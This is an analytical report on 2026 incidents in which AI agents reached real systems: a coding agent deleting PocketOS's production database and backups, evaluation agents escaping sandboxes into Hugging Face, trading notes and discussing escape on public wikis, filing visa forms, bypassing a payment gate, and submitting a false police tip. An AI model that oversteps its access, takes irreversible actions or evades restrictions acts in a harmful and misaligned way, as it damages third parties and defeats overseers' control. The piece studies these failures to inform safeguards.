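Most of this account comes from Crane, and some comes from the agent's explanation afterwards, which Crane calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to treat the details with caution for that reason. The deletion itself is not in doubt, because Railway later restored the data and changed its systems. The agent's stated reason for choosing deletion is the least reliable part of the account, because a model asked why it did something will give a plausible reason whether or not it is the true one.

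Reports also disagree on the date. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* give 24 April 2026, while others give 25 April. One report that gives 25 April calls the day a Friday, but Friday was the 24th, so the earlier date is probably right.

### What the owners didn't know about the token

According to The Verge, PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this kind of access. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* describes the token as having "blanket access". Crane complained that Railway asked for no confirmation before deleting the volume and did not confine the token to one environment. An agent that found the token in the code could therefore delete live data during a task that concerned only the staging copy.

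The accident was possible because the agent could read the file, the token permitted deleting volumes, and the token worked on the live system. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented this particular deletion.

A list of every token PocketOS had created, with its date and purpose, might not have helped. This token would have been listed with its intended purpose, and nothing would have looked wrong. The list would also have needed to show what Railway would let each token do. Audits that read code can't find this out, because the permissions are set at the hosting company and not in the customer's files.

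The list would also have needed to connect the token to the agent. Nobody had assigned the token to Cursor. The agent had it only because it could read the folder where somebody had left it, so an inventory of the agent's assigned tools and credentials would have left it out.

### Getting the data back

Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). PocketOS used a three-month-old copy instead. Particle.news reports that the rental companies were missing reservations, customer sign-ups and other records they needed over the weekend.

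Railway did have another copy. It restored the data, apparently in full, from off-site backups that it keeps for disasters. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him about the recovery. The first answer was wrong, and for a while PocketOS had to act as though the loss were permanent.

### Who blamed whom

In his account, Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's API (the interface that receives such requests) and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". He did not blame PocketOS, which had kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. After the recovery he was friendlier to Railway, writing that he had always loved the service and wanted to work with the company to improve its tools.

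Railway published a blog post that said such a deletion should never happen again and promised new policies and guardrails. One change was to broaden its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which evidently had not covered the agent's request. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* reports that Railway has also patched the API. These changes address Crane's complaint that one request could do irreversible damage without any check, though they don't amount to accepting the blame.

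Cursor does not appear to have replied publicly. Anthropic, which made the model, had published a relevant warning in its February risk report on Opus 4.6. The report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use and said that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding work without asking for permission. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026) covered the report on 11 February, more than ten weeks before the deletion.

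Given this warning, a company that builds a product on the model could hardly call the agent's behaviour unforeseeable. It is less clear that a car rental software company should have foreseen it. The report called the model's overall risk "very low but not negligible", and few customers of a coding tool are likely to read the risk report for its underlying model.

The strongest criticism applies to the token's permissions and the missing delay, because a careless employee or a thief could have sent the same request with the same token. A better model or coding tool would not have prevented that.

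### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

AI companies have also misjudged what their own agents could reach. They test new models' hacking abilities by asking them to break into simulated systems, normally without the safeguards that block such requests in released products. Without those safeguards, the limits on the test network are one of the main protections for people outside the test.

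Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to third parties. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner.

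In these tests, the operator's description, which was also the only one the model had, wrongly ruled out internet access. If asked whether it had a connection, the agent would probably have repeated the false statement from its instructions. People could discover the connection only by testing it from inside the environment or by noticing afterwards that an agent had used it.

Anthropic noticed the access only after Claude had used it. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July. It used AI agents for the search to save time, and they missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also turned out to have internet access.

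Anthropic came across the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, which the search designed to find such cases had not found. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

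This is much better evidence than the first search, but it can't rule out further incidents. By the usual statistical standard, finding all four known cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to about half. The test was also easy, since Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search. The reviewer never saw any transcript that the initial scan passed over.

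The two searches also show how much log review depends on an accurate inventory. The first search began by identifying which tests might have had internet access. Because it missed some, the company could have a complete record of an incident in its files without anyone looking at it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another review, this one covering recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. They did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

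### OpenAI's way out through a permitted service

OpenAI says it designed its hacking tests so that agents could reach the network only to install software packages, through a service the company hosted itself. That service, a product called Artifactory, fetched packages from outside and stored copies.

In practice, agents could also write files to the shared store. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing an internal research model on 7 May, and that an agent discovered this write access within a day. The agent left a note in the store for other agents, which began leaving notes of their own about what they had found.

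OpenAI's technical report describes two further stages. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to leave the test environment and break into Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026), and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the operation.

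The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. OpenAI says the agents took test solutions from Hugging Face's live database. Hugging Face found that they had accessed no customer material other than a set of challenge solutions in five datasets.

In this incident, an administrator could have checked whether agents were able to write to the package store, which they needed only for installing packages, but nobody could have listed the unknown flaw in an inventory. A review of permissions might therefore have stopped the exchange of notes in May without closing the route the agents used in July.

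The notes were also a warning, available in a shared store on OpenAI's own systems about two months before the intrusion. Anyone who had looked at the files in May could have seen that agents were using the service for something other than installing packages.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a second case, in which a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, mistakenly left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes. OpenAI's agents found it during the same series of tests. The customer could have discovered the endpoint by listing its own services. For OpenAI, the relevant fact was that its agents could reach the internet at all.

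### What outsiders pieced together

Some of OpenAI's agents left traces on public websites, which let people outside the company investigate. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Cormac Slade Byrd, found messages that agents had posted on a public wiki. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents used the posts to share test answers and discuss ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

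Others then looked for similar messages elsewhere. They matched usernames and identical strings of data, compared the wording of posts, and traced some of the activity to addresses in Microsoft's cloud, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed websites that agents had used between May and July. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports at least 12 and says the agents were seemingly built by OpenAI.

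That wording is appropriate. Matching messages can show that the same group of agents probably used several sites, but a cloud address doesn't identify the customer who rented the computer. Only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning. The wiki researchers had just the posts, and they acknowledged gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done.

Public traces are also biased toward agents that post messages, because an agent that only reads a page usually leaves just a line in the site owner's private log. The outside counts are therefore minimums for the number of sites reached, provided that the attribution is right. OpenAI's own list of affected sites would have to come from its records.

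### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Anthropic's four incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion happened in hacking tests, where a company should expect aggressive behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes problems in more ordinary work. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the detailed cases happened during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data.

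In these cases Claude had live internet access. Anthropic sorts the actions into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence".

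Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It says the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents.

News sites have since named two of the targets. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice copies of the form had failed to load. Flores (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Bypasses Payment Gate to Access Georgia Vote Counts*, reports that some of the data behind a fee were vote counts from Georgia. Anthropic's report supports the general description of both cases but not these details.

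If Cross is right about the practice forms, the agents had broader internet access than their task required. A test on a practice copy needs a connection only to that copy, and if access had been limited that way, the failed page would have ended the task. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures, but better test instructions can't be the only protection because vague tasks come up every day in real use.

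Anthropic again found the actions only afterwards, in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. The September search for hacking incidents had reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity". That statement covered only severe cases, so the October report doesn't contradict it, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that nothing else had happened.

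### The false tip in Philadelphia

One organisation, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. It runs a website where the public can send information about unsolved murders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on random web pages.

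CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. The police then found the tip in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and it had never reached an investigator.

Police objected to the delay as well as the tip (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). In a statement quoted by Fortune, they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

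For those 81 days, the police had the message but no way to tell that an AI model had written it, and because it was labeled as spam, they had no reason to look. Anthropic had a record of the model's actions but could not tell the police about them until someone or something reviewed the record. Without that review, a good log on either side would not have been enough.

The task matters as much as the form, because a random selection of web pages will include some with forms that have consequences, such as those for submitting tips, complaints, orders and applications. Anthropic knew that the model could open and use these pages, since that was the task, but had not planned for this result.

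### Switching off live internet access

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) both report the suspension. Fortune reports that Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

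The suspension is sensible as a short-term measure, since an agent without a connection can't submit a form to the police, whatever its training. But many agents are built to use the web, and a company can't fully test one on stored copies of pages. The suspension, as reported, applies to evaluations, while Anthropic's report also covers internal use, and customers' agents still work on real websites.

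The UK AI Security Institute had made a similar change after its own test, and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left access on while testing Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, which was its normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

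### Three failures that need different remedies

The operators in these incidents had made different mistakes. In some cases, nobody had recorded the access. In others, the operator knew about the access but had made it too broad or left it too broad. In the rest, the operator knew exactly what the agent could reach but had not foreseen what it would do there.

| Case | What the operator believed | What was true | Failure | Would an inventory have caught it? |
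|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four hacking tests | No internet access | Open internet | Unrecorded access | Yes, if someone tested the connection |
| OpenAI's agents leaving the test environment | No route out | An unknown software flaw | Unrecorded access | No |
| OpenAI's package store | Agents could install packages | They could also write files | Access too broad | Probably, if it covered write permissions |
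| PocketOS | The token could not delete storage | It could delete live data and backups | Access too broad | Yes, if it covered stored tokens and their scope |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Internet access | Internet access | Unforeseen use | No |
| Philadelphia tip | Use of random web pages | Use of random web pages | Unforeseen use | No |

Some cases fit more than one category. PocketOS's token granted too much access, and nobody had recorded that the agent could read it. The visa forms could count as excessive access, because the agents needed only a practice copy, or as unforeseen use, because Anthropic knew that the agents had internet access.

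An inventory would have helped most with Anthropic's hacking tests, OpenAI's package store and PocketOS, but only if it recorded what each connection or credential actually allowed. An inventory based on the design documents would have repeated the operators' mistakes by listing "no internet" for Anthropic's tests and "package installation only" for OpenAI's package store.

For the last two rows, a perfect inventory would have changed little, because the operator already knew that the agent could use the internet. Finding out what the agent did there required recording its actions and reviewing the record. The Philadelphia tip eventually came to light through Anthropic's logs, and Hugging Face's reconstruction showed what OpenAI's agents had taken.

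Logs also show access that an inventory missed, but only after an agent has used it. Even if PocketOS had reviewed its agent's activity every day, it would have found nothing about the token until the day of the deletion.

### When a log is too late

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a quick review would have come after the damage. Anthropic has tried to intervene sooner in its own tests, using a program that monitors them as they run. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

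This should help with tests like the four that were online by mistake. It seems less suited to the Philadelphia case, because the model had internet access by design and was not trying to escape. To stop the tip, a monitor would have had to recognise that one form on one web page should not be submitted.

The operator of the receiving system can also add protection. Railway's 48-hour delay works whether the request comes from an agent, a careless employee or a thief, and nobody has to recognise the request as a mistake before it arrives. But a delay helps only when the action can wait and somebody will notice it in time. PocketOS would have noticed a missing database within hours, while the Philadelphia police had no reason to look for the message in the spam records.

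Disclosure rules have the same limit. According to Cross, the White House's AI task force responded to the visa forms by demanding that companies report unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". But a company can report only behaviour it knows about, and Anthropic did not learn of its January incident until August.
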